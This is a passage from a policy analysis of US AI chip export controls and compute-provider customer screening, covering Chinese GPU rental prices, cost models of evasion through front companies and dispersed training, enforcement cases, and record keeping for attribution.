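Even a large resale premium might barely affect rents. By the bank's figures, a B200 rents for $5.42 an hour. At that rate, the rent covers the price of the chip after about 9 months of continuous use, leaving out power and the rest of the server. If a smuggled chip cost 50% more, covering its price would take 13 months. A Chinese provider could charge the ordinary rent and still make a good profit, as long as nobody confiscated the chip.

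### Why a low premium is ambiguous

The simplest explanation for a low premium is that the controls leak. Low demand could also explain it, but that fits 2026 poorly, since Huxiu puts one-year growth in Chinese demand for AI computing at 417% and growth in supply at 128%.

Demand can still be low for particular machines. An executive quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* said "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time". Training needs big clusters, while running finished models needs small ones, and some machines sit idle outside peak hours. A single H100 server in Zhejiang may be cheap because it is no use for training a large model.

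Legal supply also affects the premium. The 1,024 H200s in eastern China might have arrived lawfully, since the United States had by then cleared exports of that chip. Chinese chips also limit the premium, because customers who can make do with Huawei will pay only a limited amount more for Nvidia. Market participants expected new Huawei clusters to ease the shortage late in the year. In that case, a low premium would show that Chinese companies had a substitute for Nvidia chips, which is a different problem for the controls than smuggling.

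### Large clusters

Most of these prices are for one server or a few, so they are a poor guide to the price of the thousands of connected chips that a frontier training run needs. Prices in the two markets seem to be diverging. SemiAnalysis reported on 4 December that contract rents for the B300 and the related GB300 fell 10% in November. Elon Musk replied that the average combined two markets, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026), with rents still rising sharply for big clusters with fast connections and falling only for those below about 5,000 chips with slower networks.

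Musk's company, SpaceX, rents out computing power and was looking for more to rent, so he has an interest in how people see this market. But the split is plausible, and it matters for measuring evasion. A front company can probably rent one server at close to the ordinary price. To rent 5,000 connected chips, it would have to find a provider that has them available and doesn't look too closely at a very large new client. The 128-server cluster is the only large Chinese offer among these figures. At $2.94 an hour, it was about 5% above the estimated one-year price for a single H200 abroad. But the cluster was offered on a three-year contract, which normally costs less than a one-year contract, so the premium for contracts of the same length was probably higher.

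### Before and after the remote access rule

The rule should raise rents in China and lower them abroad. Chinese companies that lose access to chips abroad will compete for the ones at home, while foreign data centers that lose Chinese tenants will have to attract others. A fall in rents abroad can therefore raise the premium even if rents in China don't change.

Some signs of the fall have appeared abroad. Stan reported on 25 November that B300 rents were dropping as Asian data centers looked for American customers. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that, of the two Blackwell chips, the B200 rose to $9.52 an hour in the week to 28 November while the B300 fell to $10.85. Tencent's big Japanese contract was for B200s, so if the loss of Chinese tenants were pushing down the whole market, the B200 should have fallen too. SemiAnalysis's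 November figure also covers more than two weeks before the rule, when Chinese companies were rushing to reserve capacity.

For China itself, there is only one reading of the composite index, from the day after the rule began, which is not enough to compare prices before and after. SMM has published the index every trading day since 21 September, so anyone with the full series could make that comparison.

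### What would tell the explanations apart

Rental prices need to be read together with how many chips are in use. If Nvidia chips in China are cheap to rent and nearly all in use, restricted chips are probably getting past the export controls. If they are cheap but idle, demand is weak. Utilisation figures for individual chip models would largely show which is the case.

It also helps to compare rental prices for Nvidia and Huawei chips in the same Chinese city. Vouchers, electricity prices and swings in demand affect both, but American export controls mainly restrict Nvidia chips. If Nvidia rental prices rose relative to Huawei's soon after the controls changed, the controls would be the likely cause, unless new Huawei chips had come onto the market at the same time.

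Rental prices abroad are more direct evidence about screening. Since 1 September 2026, SMM has published rents for H100s and H200s in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia by contract length. If data centers there turn Chinese customers away, rents for the same chip and contract length should fall in Malaysia and rise in China. If those customers return through front companies and resellers, the gap between Malaysian and Chinese rents should widen and then narrow.

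But these are advertised retail prices, and the remote access rule still lets a Chinese company rent a few servers in most countries, so retail rents could stay flat even if the rule worked perfectly. A proper test would compare quotes for clusters above the threshold, at least 760 connected H100s, from before and after the grace period ends on 17 February 2027. Until then, existing Chinese tenants have little reason to bid up rents in China.

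## What evasion costs states, companies and non-state groups

Besides paying the hourly rent, an evader needs someone to run the front company. If its chips are spread over several sites, they do less useful work than they would in one building. A provider that finds out who the customer really is can also close the account halfway through a run.

### A simple cost model

These costs fit into one formula:

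cost = B × (1 + m) ÷ e × (1 + p × r)

B, the open-market bill, is what an unrestricted customer would pay to do the same training at one site. The markup, m, covers everything intermediaries add, such as a reseller's margin and the fees of nominees and agents. Efficiency, e, is the useful work the rented chips do as a share of what the same chips would do in one place. The chance that the provider cuts the customer off is p, and r is the share of the run the customer then has to repeat.

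At $3 per GPU-hour, $10 million rents about 1,500 H100s for 90 days, which is twice the remote access rule's limit and somewhat more computing than DeepSeek-V3 took. If evasion adds a 30% markup, the bill rises to $13 million. If it also cuts efficiency to 70%, the customer needs 1 ÷ 0.7 times as many hours at the marked-up price, and the bill rises to $18.6 million. A 20% chance of having to repeat half the run adds another 10% on average, bringing the expected total to $20.4 million, about double the price without evasion.

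All of these inputs are assumptions. Nobody has published how much a front company or a chain of resellers adds to the cost of a rental contract, and it can't be inferred from the price premium in China. Nobody knows the chance of being cut off either, because the public cases are all customers who were caught. The efficiency assumption has slightly better support, but only from Rahman's simulations of dispersed training. The model is therefore useful for comparing one kind of cost with another, but not for estimating what any real evader pays.

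The $10 million also covers only the final run. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) notes that a project may use two to four times as much computing in total as the final run, because developers test and refine a model first. The whole project would then cost $20 million to $40 million, before the cost of evasion. But much of the testing can run in small pieces, on chips that the developer rents or owns lawfully.

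### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Assumed value | Total if the problem disappears | Total if it is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markup | 30% | $15.7 million | $25.1 million |
| Efficiency | 70% | $14.3 million | $40.9 million (at 35%) |
| Chance of being cut off | 20% | $18.6 million | $22.3 million |
| Share of the run repeated | Half | $18.6 million | $22.3 million |

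Efficiency affects the total cost most. Making it "twice as bad" by halving the useful work is somewhat harsher than doubling the waste from 30% to 60%, but even doubling the waste brings the total to $35.8 million.

Efficiency is partly the customer's own choice, though. A company that uses a front company to rent all its chips in one building loses no efficiency to dispersal, and pays $10 million × 1.3 × 1.1, or $14.3 million. A company that rents under its own name at three sites just below the limit pays no markup and has little reason to fear being cut off, but it works at 70% efficiency, so it pays $10 million ÷ 0.7, which is also $14.3 million. With these inputs, using a front company saves no money, provided that the three sites don't count as linked. It becomes worthwhile when the job is too big to split among a few sites, or if front companies turn out to be cheaper than assumed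 here.

Being cut off seems to do a customer surprisingly little harm, and it may do a competent customer even less. If its account is closed, a customer that regularly saves its partly trained model elsewhere loses a few hours or days of work, any rent it paid in advance, and the time it takes to find new chips.

However, the formula allows for only one cut-off. If every new attempt runs the same risk, the expected extra work is p × r ÷ (1 − p). If screening catches 20% of evaders, the extra work is 12.5% instead of 10%, still only a nuisance to a customer with money. At 80%, the extra work would be 200%, nearly tripling the total bill to about $56 million.

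### What an actor can lose besides the run

The formula counts only computing. An actor may also lose property, business partners or freedom if a government traces the rental back to it. These losses can be included by adding a term, q × A, where q is the chance that the actor is traced and punished and A is the value of what it would lose.

The next table applies the longer formula to four invented customers. Each uses one site, so efficiency is 100%, and each has to repeat half its work if a provider cuts it off.

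| Customer | Bill | Markup | Chance of being cut off | Cost of computing | Expected further loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with an old front company | $10 million | 50% | 10% | $15.8 million | 5% of $2 million | $15.9 million |
| Start-up with few foreign assets | $10 million | 30% | 20% | $14.3 million | 5% of $20 million | $15.3 million |
| Large company with business abroad | $10 million | 30% | 20% | $14.3 million | 2% of $1 billion | $34.3 million |
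| Criminal group running an existing model | $50,000 | 20% | 50% | $75,000 | Prison | $75,000 and the risk of prison |

Computing costs about the same for the first three, but their further losses differ. For the large company, a 2% chance of punishment costs more than everything else combined. These percentages are also guesses, but the ranking would stay the same even if they changed quite a lot.

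### Companies

A big company can easily pay double for $10 million of computing. Tencent, for example, had agreed to spend $1.2 billion on a single Japanese contract. But such a company's investors expect audited accounts, its engineers know where the chips are, and the US can penalize its foreign subsidiaries, as it did in November when it added one of Alibaba's to the Entity List. A start-up has fewer such ties, so it risks less by evading screening.

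Companies also have the widest choice of lawful alternatives. They can stay under the limit, rent inside the United States, apply for a licence, or buy whatever chips their own government and the US government allow. No company should pay more for evasion than its best alternative costs, which limits the markup a front company can charge.

Most of these alternatives are poor substitutes for one very large cluster. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $140 million to $280 million at open prices, and about $290 million to $570 million with the markup, waste and risk assumed at the start. A leading company could afford this, but it would struggle to find a provider willing to rent 30,000 connected GPUs to an unfamiliar customer. Screening therefore has the best chance of stopping a company when it attempts a frontier-scale run.

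Companies are in a hurry, too. Rahman borrows a formula for the longest sensible training run:

T = 1 ÷ (growth in chip performance per dollar + growth in algorithmic efficiency + growth in spending)

A training run longer than about 4.5 months will lose to one that starts later, because the later run will have better chips, better methods and a bigger budget. This limit assumes that current growth rates continue (1.37-fold a year for chips, 3-fold for methods and 3.5-fold for budgets, converted to continuous rates). A company that loses three months because a provider closes its account has lost most of that time.

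### States

China's government can give its intelligence services years to build a front company with real staff, real customers and a clean record. It can afford any plausible markup. If one front company fails, the government loses that company and perhaps an agent or two, but unlike a public company, it has no shareholders who might sell their shares.

The Chinese state also needs rented chips less than anyone else. It has Chinese chips, legally imported Nvidia chips and smuggled ones, and it can get more from domestic companies. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) argues that a small number of advanced chips would probably add nothing to what China can already do at home. A state also has a good reason not to train a secret military model on a rented cluster, since the machines are on someone else's premises and subject to another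 country's laws.

Heim and Egan point out that a country could free its own chips for training by running many small jobs on rented chips abroad, each too small to attract attention. This would not require lying to a provider, so identity checks would miss it. A steady rise in the country's total rentals might reveal it.

A state is harder to stop if it is willing to wait. Rahman estimates that a developer could match DeepSeek-V3's training with about $6.3 million of hardware, spread over seven sites of 16 chips each. Renting the same amount of computing openly would cost roughly as much, though the estimate excludes electricity and any smuggler's margin. Training on those 112 chips would take about two years, which is far too slow for a company but may be acceptable to a ministry that wants one particular capability. Customer screening does not affect this route, because a state that owns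 the chips has no provider to deceive.

North Korea and Iran have far fewer chips of their own than China does, so a few hundred rented GPUs could matter much more to them. Every sanctions check also flags their names. If screening directly hinders any government, it is probably one of these two, though there is no public count of how often either has tried to rent high-end GPUs or been refused.

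### How much computing each purpose needs

It is hard to place non-state groups on this scale without knowing what they want to do. The table gives the cost of renting compute on the open market at $2 to $4 per H100-hour, with the chips running at 40% of full speed.

| Purpose | Computing | H100s | Open-market bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 10^26 FLOP | About 32,500 for 90 days | $140 million–$280 million |
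| Training a model at the EU threshold | 10^25 FLOP | About 3,250 for 90 days | $14 million–$28 million |
| Training a specialised biological model | 10^23 FLOP | About 33 for 90 days | $140,000–$280,000 |
| Fine-tuning a very large existing model | About 6 × 10^20 FLOP | Dozens or hundreds, for hours | $900–$1,800 in theory |
| Running a very large existing model | Depends on use | About 24 at a time | $35,000–$70,000 a month |

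The biological figure comes from the US executive order of October 2023, which set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. It is not a measurement of how much computing a dangerous model needs, and some worrying models need much less. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that existing specialised models already raised concerns about biochemical weapons without using massive amounts of computing. They deliberately left such models out of their proposed screening scheme because a threshold low enough to catch them would overwhelm the government with useless reports.

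The last two rows describe Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of one). The usual formula for training compute is six operations per active parameter per token, so training on a billion tokens, or several thousand books, would take 6 × 104 billion × 1 billion, or about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. The actual cost would be higher than this implies, because the model is too large to fit on a few chips and the chips spend time exchanging data, but even ten times the theoretical cost would be under $20,000.

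In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) draws the same contrast between training and use. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a single small cluster can run it afterwards.

### Criminal and terrorist groups

A criminal gang can perhaps raise a few hundred thousand dollars for computing, and a terrorist cell often much less. Neither is likely to employ people who have trained a large model. These groups could not carry out a frontier training run even without screening, so keeping them away from 30,000 GPUs achieves very little.

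Falling costs will change this over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The cost of a $200 million training run would then fall to $1 million in almost five years at the slow rate, or about 16 months at the fast one. The group would still need to know the improved methods.

It can get a comparable model sooner by waiting for a developer to release one for free. The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen. On all of these estimates, a comparable model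 is free to download well before training one becomes affordable.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the model ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, which scores models on real users' tasks. Closed models have since moved ahead again. In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on one widely used index. This gap matters a great deal to a company choosing a supplier, but much less to a gang that wants competent help with hacking.

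Such a gang may not need to train a model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A rule about training runs does not apply to a case like this, because someone else finished training the model months earlier.

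Developers can make their releases less useful to criminals. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before release. Restoring a removed skill should be harder than undoing a model's habit of refusing requests, because the group has to supply the missing knowledge. Large gains in ability also take a lot of computing. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is based on an existing one, Kimi K3, and used substantially more computing in the later stage of training.

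### What screening could still catch

Most people can't run Kimi K3.1 Pro at home because its weights are too large for a single consumer machine. 问舟 gives their size as about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed version needs at least 18 of them, which in practice means three servers with eight H100s each. A small group would have to rent those servers or use somebody else's copy.

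Using a model hosted by another company is much cheaper for light work than running one's own copy. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists Moonshot's price as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. But the host can see the requests and block the account. A group that wants privacy has to pay for its own servers, which gives a compute provider a chance to screen it.

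Screening is unlikely to catch a non-state group renting these servers. They amount to about 3% of the remote access rule's limit, and thousands of honest start-ups rent as many. Sanctions and payment checks would stop careless groups, but otherwise the screening mainly leaves a record of who paid, which could help investigators later.

Heavy use is easier to notice. Barnett points out that a model can become more capable when it runs for longer on each problem, and that if dangerous results need a lot of this extra computing, only large clusters may be able to supply it. A gang that wanted to run thousands of copies of a model at once would also have to rent hundreds or thousands of GPUs, and would face the sales teams, deposits and ownership questions that a small customer avoids.

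Screening can also hinder non-state groups by slowing the companies whose models they download. If limits on foreign rentals slow Moonshot down, the free model available to criminals next year will be weaker than it would have been. This seems to me the best remaining argument that screening training customers hinders these groups, though it depends on export controls slowing the companies. Screening also does nothing about models already released. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte in total, and nobody can verify that every copy of such a file is gone.

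If leading developers stopped publishing model weights, the older argument would regain some force. Groups would then have to steal a model, pay for access or train one, and training one would expose them to a compute provider's screening.

### Who the experts think is constrained

Expert opinion on the threshold has shifted since 2023, largely because the amounts of computing used in training have changed. Heim and Egan supported 10^26 operations as a starting threshold that year because it excluded every existing model and would catch the next generation. Kaplan's training figures for Claude show that this threshold now misses some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has proposed 10^25 instead, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Based on the table above, that change would cut the smallest bill that triggers the rule from at least $140 million to at least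 $14 million. The rule would then cover many more companies, but still hardly any criminal or terrorist groups.

Researchers disagree more sharply about evaders who split their work. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that finding more than ten providers with enough capacity for a large run would be a "formidable challenge", and that doing so unnoticed would be even harder. But Rahman's simulations suggest that a developer doesn't need large providers. Small clusters with $31 million of hardware could reach 10^25 FLOP, although 10^26 would take about $3.8 billion.

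These findings conflict less than they seem to. At 10^26, Rahman's evader needs more than 4,700 separate sites, which is surely also a formidable challenge. At 10^25 it needs only 34, so the older view looks too confident at that scale. Rahman also assumes that the evader buys its chips and may run them for two years, so his figures apply better to a patient state than to a company renting for 90 days. He describes the extra cost as economically unpalatable today and expects developers to pay it only if regulation starts to block them.

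*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that within a decade, outsiders could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs if dispersed training keeps improving.

Anthropic's disclosure set off the same argument among outsiders within a day. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" of the year's Claude models need not include the strongest ones. He guessed that the strongest took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that new methods might bring an equivalent model down to 10^26. If he is right, training a model of that level still costs well over $100 million, and only states and large companies can attempt it. But his figures are guesses from outside the company, and the dangerous capabilities may appear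 in models much smaller than the best one. Barnett thinks nobody currently knows what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

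## Delay, deterrence and attribution as separate goals

A check that lets an evader through can still do some good. AWS and Google supplied Ho Jun Jia with $5.4 million of computing under another man's name, so their checks didn't stop him. But investigators traced the fraud to him, a Singapore court jailed him for ten years, and the sentence may deter others.

It helps to judge screening against three separate goals. Delay means an actor gets computing power later, or gets less of it. Deterrence means an actor who could probably get through screening doesn't try. Attribution means investigators can establish afterwards who used the machines.

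A check can serve one goal well and another badly. Suppose a provider uncovers a front company on day 85 of a 90-day training run. If the customer has saved its model elsewhere, the provider has caused almost no delay, but it has nearly three months of evidence. A provider that rejects a suspicious customer after the first email may delay it by a few weeks but never learn who it was.

### How much time a delay buys

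The usual way to put a number on delay starts from effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods. A method that gets the same result from half the operations counts as a doubling. Suppose that effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and that screening leaves an evader with a share f of what it would otherwise have. The evader reaches the level it was denied once growth has made up the loss, when f × g^t = 1. Solving for t, in years, gives

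t = ln(1/f) ÷ ln(g)

If the evader keeps a third of its computing and effective compute grows fourfold a year, the delay is 1.10 ÷ 1.39 = 0.79 years, or a little over nine months. At 18-fold growth it is just under five months. Faster growth shortens the delay because the evader takes less time to regain the compute it lost, but the evader still has only a third of its rivals' effective compute.

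We can replace these assumed growth rates with the ones Rahman used in 2026 to calculate the longest sensible training run. Multiplying his figures for chips (1.37), methods (3) and spending (3.5) gives growth of about 14.4-fold a year, which implies a delay of 4.9 months. The figure for methods is the least certain. The estimates Barnett cites range from 3 to 60, and at 60 total growth would be about 288-fold a year.

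| Share of computing left | Delay at 4-fold growth | Delay at 14.4-fold growth | Delay at 288-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 3.5 months | 1.8 months | 0.9 months |
| Half | 6 months | 3.1 months | 1.5 months |
| A third | 9.5 months | 4.9 months | 2.3 months |
| A tenth | 20 months | 10.4 months | 4.9 months |

The share f is even less certain than the growth rate. In the cost model above, evasion roughly doubled the bill, so a customer with a fixed budget would get half as much computing and lose about three months at the middle growth rate. But f is a share of all the computing the actor can use, including chips at home. A company that did a third of its computing abroad and lost all of it would be set back by less than two months. Nobody seems to know the real share for any Chinese developer.

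The formula also assumes that the evader's computing grows as fast as everyone else's, which a fixed limit such as 12,000,000 TPP at one site may prevent. In the extreme case, the evader can never add a chip, so its effective computing grows only through better methods, threefold a year, while its rivals' grows 14.4-fold. If it starts with a third of their computing, it begins 4.9 months behind, and it is 12 months behind after one year and 19 months behind after two. A real company would find more sites or buy chips at home, so its delay should grow more slowly than this.

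Open-weight releases limit how long screening can delay someone who only wants to use a capable model, because the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

How soon a rule takes effect also matters. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the Commerce Department made its 2022 chip rules enforceable before the public comment period ended, to prevent stockpiling. Customers can't stockpile rented computing time in the same way, but they can rush to finish a training run during a grace period and keep the model's weights.

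Some of the delay comes from the licensing queue. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, wrote that the Bureau of Industry and Security took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. At the 2025 average, a host with large Chinese tenants would have to apply by 17 December to get an answer before the February deadline, and an application to rent thousands of Blackwell chips to a Chinese company would probably take longer. Only hosts and customers who tell the truth face this kind of delay, which gives customers one more reason to use a front company.

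### Why the chance of being caught matters more than the penalty

The cost model above put the expected loss from punishment at q × A, the chance of being caught times the penalty, so on paper it makes no difference which of the two a government doubles. In practice the penalty has a ceiling, because a court can't take more than the offender has:

expected loss = q × min(A, W)

Here W is the wealth a court can reach. A front company with $200,000 in the bank and a 5% chance of a $10 million fine has an expected loss of $10,000. Doubling the chance of being caught doubles that loss to $20,000, but doubling the fine doesn't change it.

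Prison has no such ceiling, but it is far off and easy to discount. A broker collects a commission this month and might face trial in three years, if at all. Few brokers know the maximum sentence, but most would hear if someone they traded with had been arrested. Research on ordinary crime mostly finds that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. That research rarely studies export managers, so it supports the point only indirectly.

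Large companies are a partial exception. They have a lot that a court or supplier could take away, so a heavier penalty adds some deterrence.

American penalties are already severe. One accused smuggler faces up to 20 years in prison (Uko 2026), and export law allows civil fines that can reach twice the value of the transaction. There is much more room to improve the odds of detection than to increase the penalties.

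### The enforcement record in 2025 and 2026

Prosecutors have brought several large cases over AI chips. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counts four between November 2025 and October 2026, with eleven people charged and two guilty pleas. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts five. Faisal describes a common pattern in which a front company buys the hardware, the paperwork names a buyer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the goods on to China.

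The accused smuggler in Uko's article is Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announces his arrest on 1 October and alleges that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to get servers to China. An FBI official said Lui had sold them to the Chinese government. No court has tried these allegations yet.

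A week later Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor in a case involving the server maker Supermicro, pleaded guilty to four felonies, including obstruction of justice. According to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026), surveillance footage allegedly shows Sun and another man loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer so they could put them on dummy servers meant to fool inspectors. Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is now due in March 2027.

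All of these cases involve shipped machines. There seems to be no public case in which the United States charged anyone with an export offence for renting out computing power, or fined a compute provider for failing to identify a customer. The main reason is that the export rules didn't clearly cover rentals until November 2026. The lack of cloud cases therefore isn't evidence that enforcement failed or that customers behaved well.

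Charles Parks obtained cloud computing under false pretences in 2021, and prosecutors indicted him in 2024. One case is weak evidence of how long others would take, and nobody appears to have published an average for chip cases. But if a breach of the remote access rule took as long to reach court, a company that signs a lease through a front company this month would face charges in late 2029, long after it had replaced the model it trained.

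Suppliers can punish much faster than courts. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, about 17 months before the government put the company on the Entity List. A host that wants more chips probably fears a quick cutoff by Nvidia more than a later listing by the government.

Nobody knows how many smugglers there are, so this record can't be used to calculate the chance of being caught. Prosecutions could rise because investigators are catching a larger share of smugglers or because there are more smugglers to catch. The defendants who have appeared in court are also the ones American police could arrest. A buyer in Shenzhen has little to fear from a court in Los Angeles, so the cases mainly deter the brokers, company owners and contractors that the buyer needs. If those people get nervous, some will quit and the rest will charge more, so the first sign of successful deterrence might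 be a higher markup.

### The agency that has to catch them

The Bureau of Industry and Security grew before it shrank. GAO found that its funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, increasing by $97 million, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. About 60% of the new money came in 2022 and 2023, and the bureau spent those increases mainly on enforcing controls against Russia and on a new office for the security of information technology.

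Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reports that BIS had 247 enforcement positions, up by 76 over the period. The bureau then asked Congress for another $132 million for fiscal year 2026, partly to hire almost 200 special agents and 18 export control officers, who check compliance abroad. Malaysia has 117 data centers by Mustaffa's count. If the 18 new officers visited only those data centers, each would have six or seven to cover.

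GAO recommended that the Commerce Department plan its workforce for the long term, and the department agreed. Then a lot of people left. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports staff turnover of nearly 20% at the bureau and a fall of about 25% in the number of licences it processed. (Turnover isn't the same as a net loss, since the bureau may have replaced some of those who went.)

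Warren also writes in her letter that the bureau added nobody to the Entity List between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026, compared with 465 additions in 2023. She opposes the administration, but she took the 2023 figure from the bureau's own annual report. The trade truce with China may explain the drop just as well as the staff shortage does. Either way, a company that set up a new affiliate in those months had little reason to expect it to be listed.

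The most detailed look at enforcement is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). It covers post-shipment verifications, in which an officer visits a foreign buyer to check whether the goods are there and being used properly. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, the bureau selected 642 of about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong for such a visit, or about one in 14,600.

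Most exports are harmless and the bureau picks the riskier ones to check, so the ratio is less bad than it sounds. The bureau's handling of the exports it selected is harder to excuse. The auditors found 99 of the 642 verifications still open in the bureau's files, and officers had never carried out 23 of them. Of the other 76, half had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with an unsatisfactory result, nobody had added the Chinese company to the watch list that triggers closer screening, and in five nobody had opened the preliminary investigation that the bureau's guidance called for. The bureau's managers learned about the backlog from the auditors, partly because the case-tracking software couldn't send reminders.

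So a buyer could fail an inspection and suffer no consequences for months or years, which is a serious problem for deterrence. The bureau accepted the auditors' recommendations and promised better supervision. The audit covers only shipped goods. Visits will be less useful for rentals, because an officer can count the GPUs in a rack but has to read the host's records to find out who is using them.

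### What records let an investigator reconstruct

Heim and colleagues list record keeping as one of four jobs that compute providers could do for regulators. One use of the records is to identify who was responsible after an incident. They compare this to airlines keeping passenger lists and to the records that some countries require telephone and internet companies to keep. Record keeping is separate from reporting, so a provider can hold the evidence for years without sending it to anyone.

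| Record | What it can establish | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Which account paid, how much and when | The payer may be a front company or a reseller |
| Contract and sign-up papers | Who signed, and what they declared about owners and use | The declarations may be false |
| Logins | When people connected, from which addresses and devices | A relay can hide the real location |
| Chip type, hours and power draw | An upper limit on the size of the job | They don't show who ran it |

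The records are much stronger evidence when combined. In the earlier example, a Shanghai lab rents 1,000 H100s in Japan through resellers in Kuala Lumpur and Singapore. The data center's machine records show that the chips ran for 90 days at around 40% of full speed, or about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, close to what DeepSeek-V3 took. Its bank records show a payment from Singapore on the third of each month. The Singapore reseller's bank records show a slightly larger payment from Kuala Lumpur on the first, and the Kuala Lumpur reseller's show one from Shanghai a few days before that. An investigator who has all these records can name the lab even if its engineers disguised every login.

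But obtaining it requires help in Japan, Singapore and Malaysia. The company in Kuala Lumpur, whose records matter most, is also the easiest to close. Some facts would be unavailable even with full cooperation. Heim and colleagues note that a provider can't tell what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

A screening question that fails to stop an evader can still help convict someone, because a false answer can be useful evidence. The bureau can infer "knowledge" from circumstances, but a signed statement that the customer has no Chinese parent, alongside a bank transfer from that parent, is far easier to explain to a jury. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the remote access rule requires overseas data centers serving companies in countries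 such as China, Russia and Iran to identify their end users, so many more such statements should soon be on file.

### How long records last and who may see them

US export regulations have long required companies to keep records of an export for five years. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the record-keeping part of the regulations among those that the remote access rule amends. These duties concern the sale or transfer of chips, not login histories or machine records. No general US rule seems to set how long a compute provider must keep those histories and records, and European data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need.

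Limits on how long hosts keep records matter because investigators tend to seek those records late. If a host deletes login records after a year and a case takes three years, the investigator may be able to prove who paid for the account but not who used it. That may be enough for an Entity List entry, which requires only reasonable cause, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

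In the United States, investigators can generally get a customer's name, payment details and connection times with a subpoena, but they usually need a warrant from a judge to get the contents of the customer's files. Intelligence agencies have separate powers. As Tan wrote in May 2026, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the country.

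American officials mostly have to rely on the host's cooperation to get information about a foreign-owned data center in Johor. They can refuse a licence to a host that won't answer, but how much influence this gives them depends largely on whether the host needs more chips.

### The case for leaving some rentals alone

These surveillance powers support an argument against strict controls. A Chinese lab that trains on American-run machines may reveal how much computing it uses, when its big runs start and how well they go. If the government forces the lab off those machines, it will train on others that American agencies can't see. Tan suggests that this visibility may be one reason Washington left cloud access unregulated for so long, but calls its value an open question.

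The argument is stronger than it first sounds, because outsiders are bad at estimating training runs, as Kaplan's figures for Claude showed. A provider could use its billing records instead.

Still, most of the known training takes place in countries such as Malaysia and Japan, where rentals probably reveal less than they would in Virginia. Customers who expect surveillance will also keep their most sensitive work elsewhere. Even when the agency learns about a training run, the lab keeps the weights, and the agency gains only a better estimate of how good they are. Allowing the run in exchange for that estimate is a bad choice if the model is dangerous, but it may be reasonable if the lab was going to publish the weights anyway.

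Licensing could provide some of both. The bureau could approve a rental on condition that the host keeps detailed records and hands them over, much as it attached customer checks to certain chip exports in its January 2026 notice. The remote access rule also leaves a gap for rentals inside the United States, which, intentionally or not, steers Chinese companies to where surveillance law reaches furthest.

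### When the goals conflict

When a provider suspects a customer, it has to choose between refusing service and watching what the customer does. Suppose the doubts arise on day 30 of a 90-day training run on 1,500 H100s. Closing the account immediately limits how much training the customer completes, but it also alerts the customer that something gave it away. The customer may then correct the mistake and return under another name, much as Funnull kept returning to Amazon.

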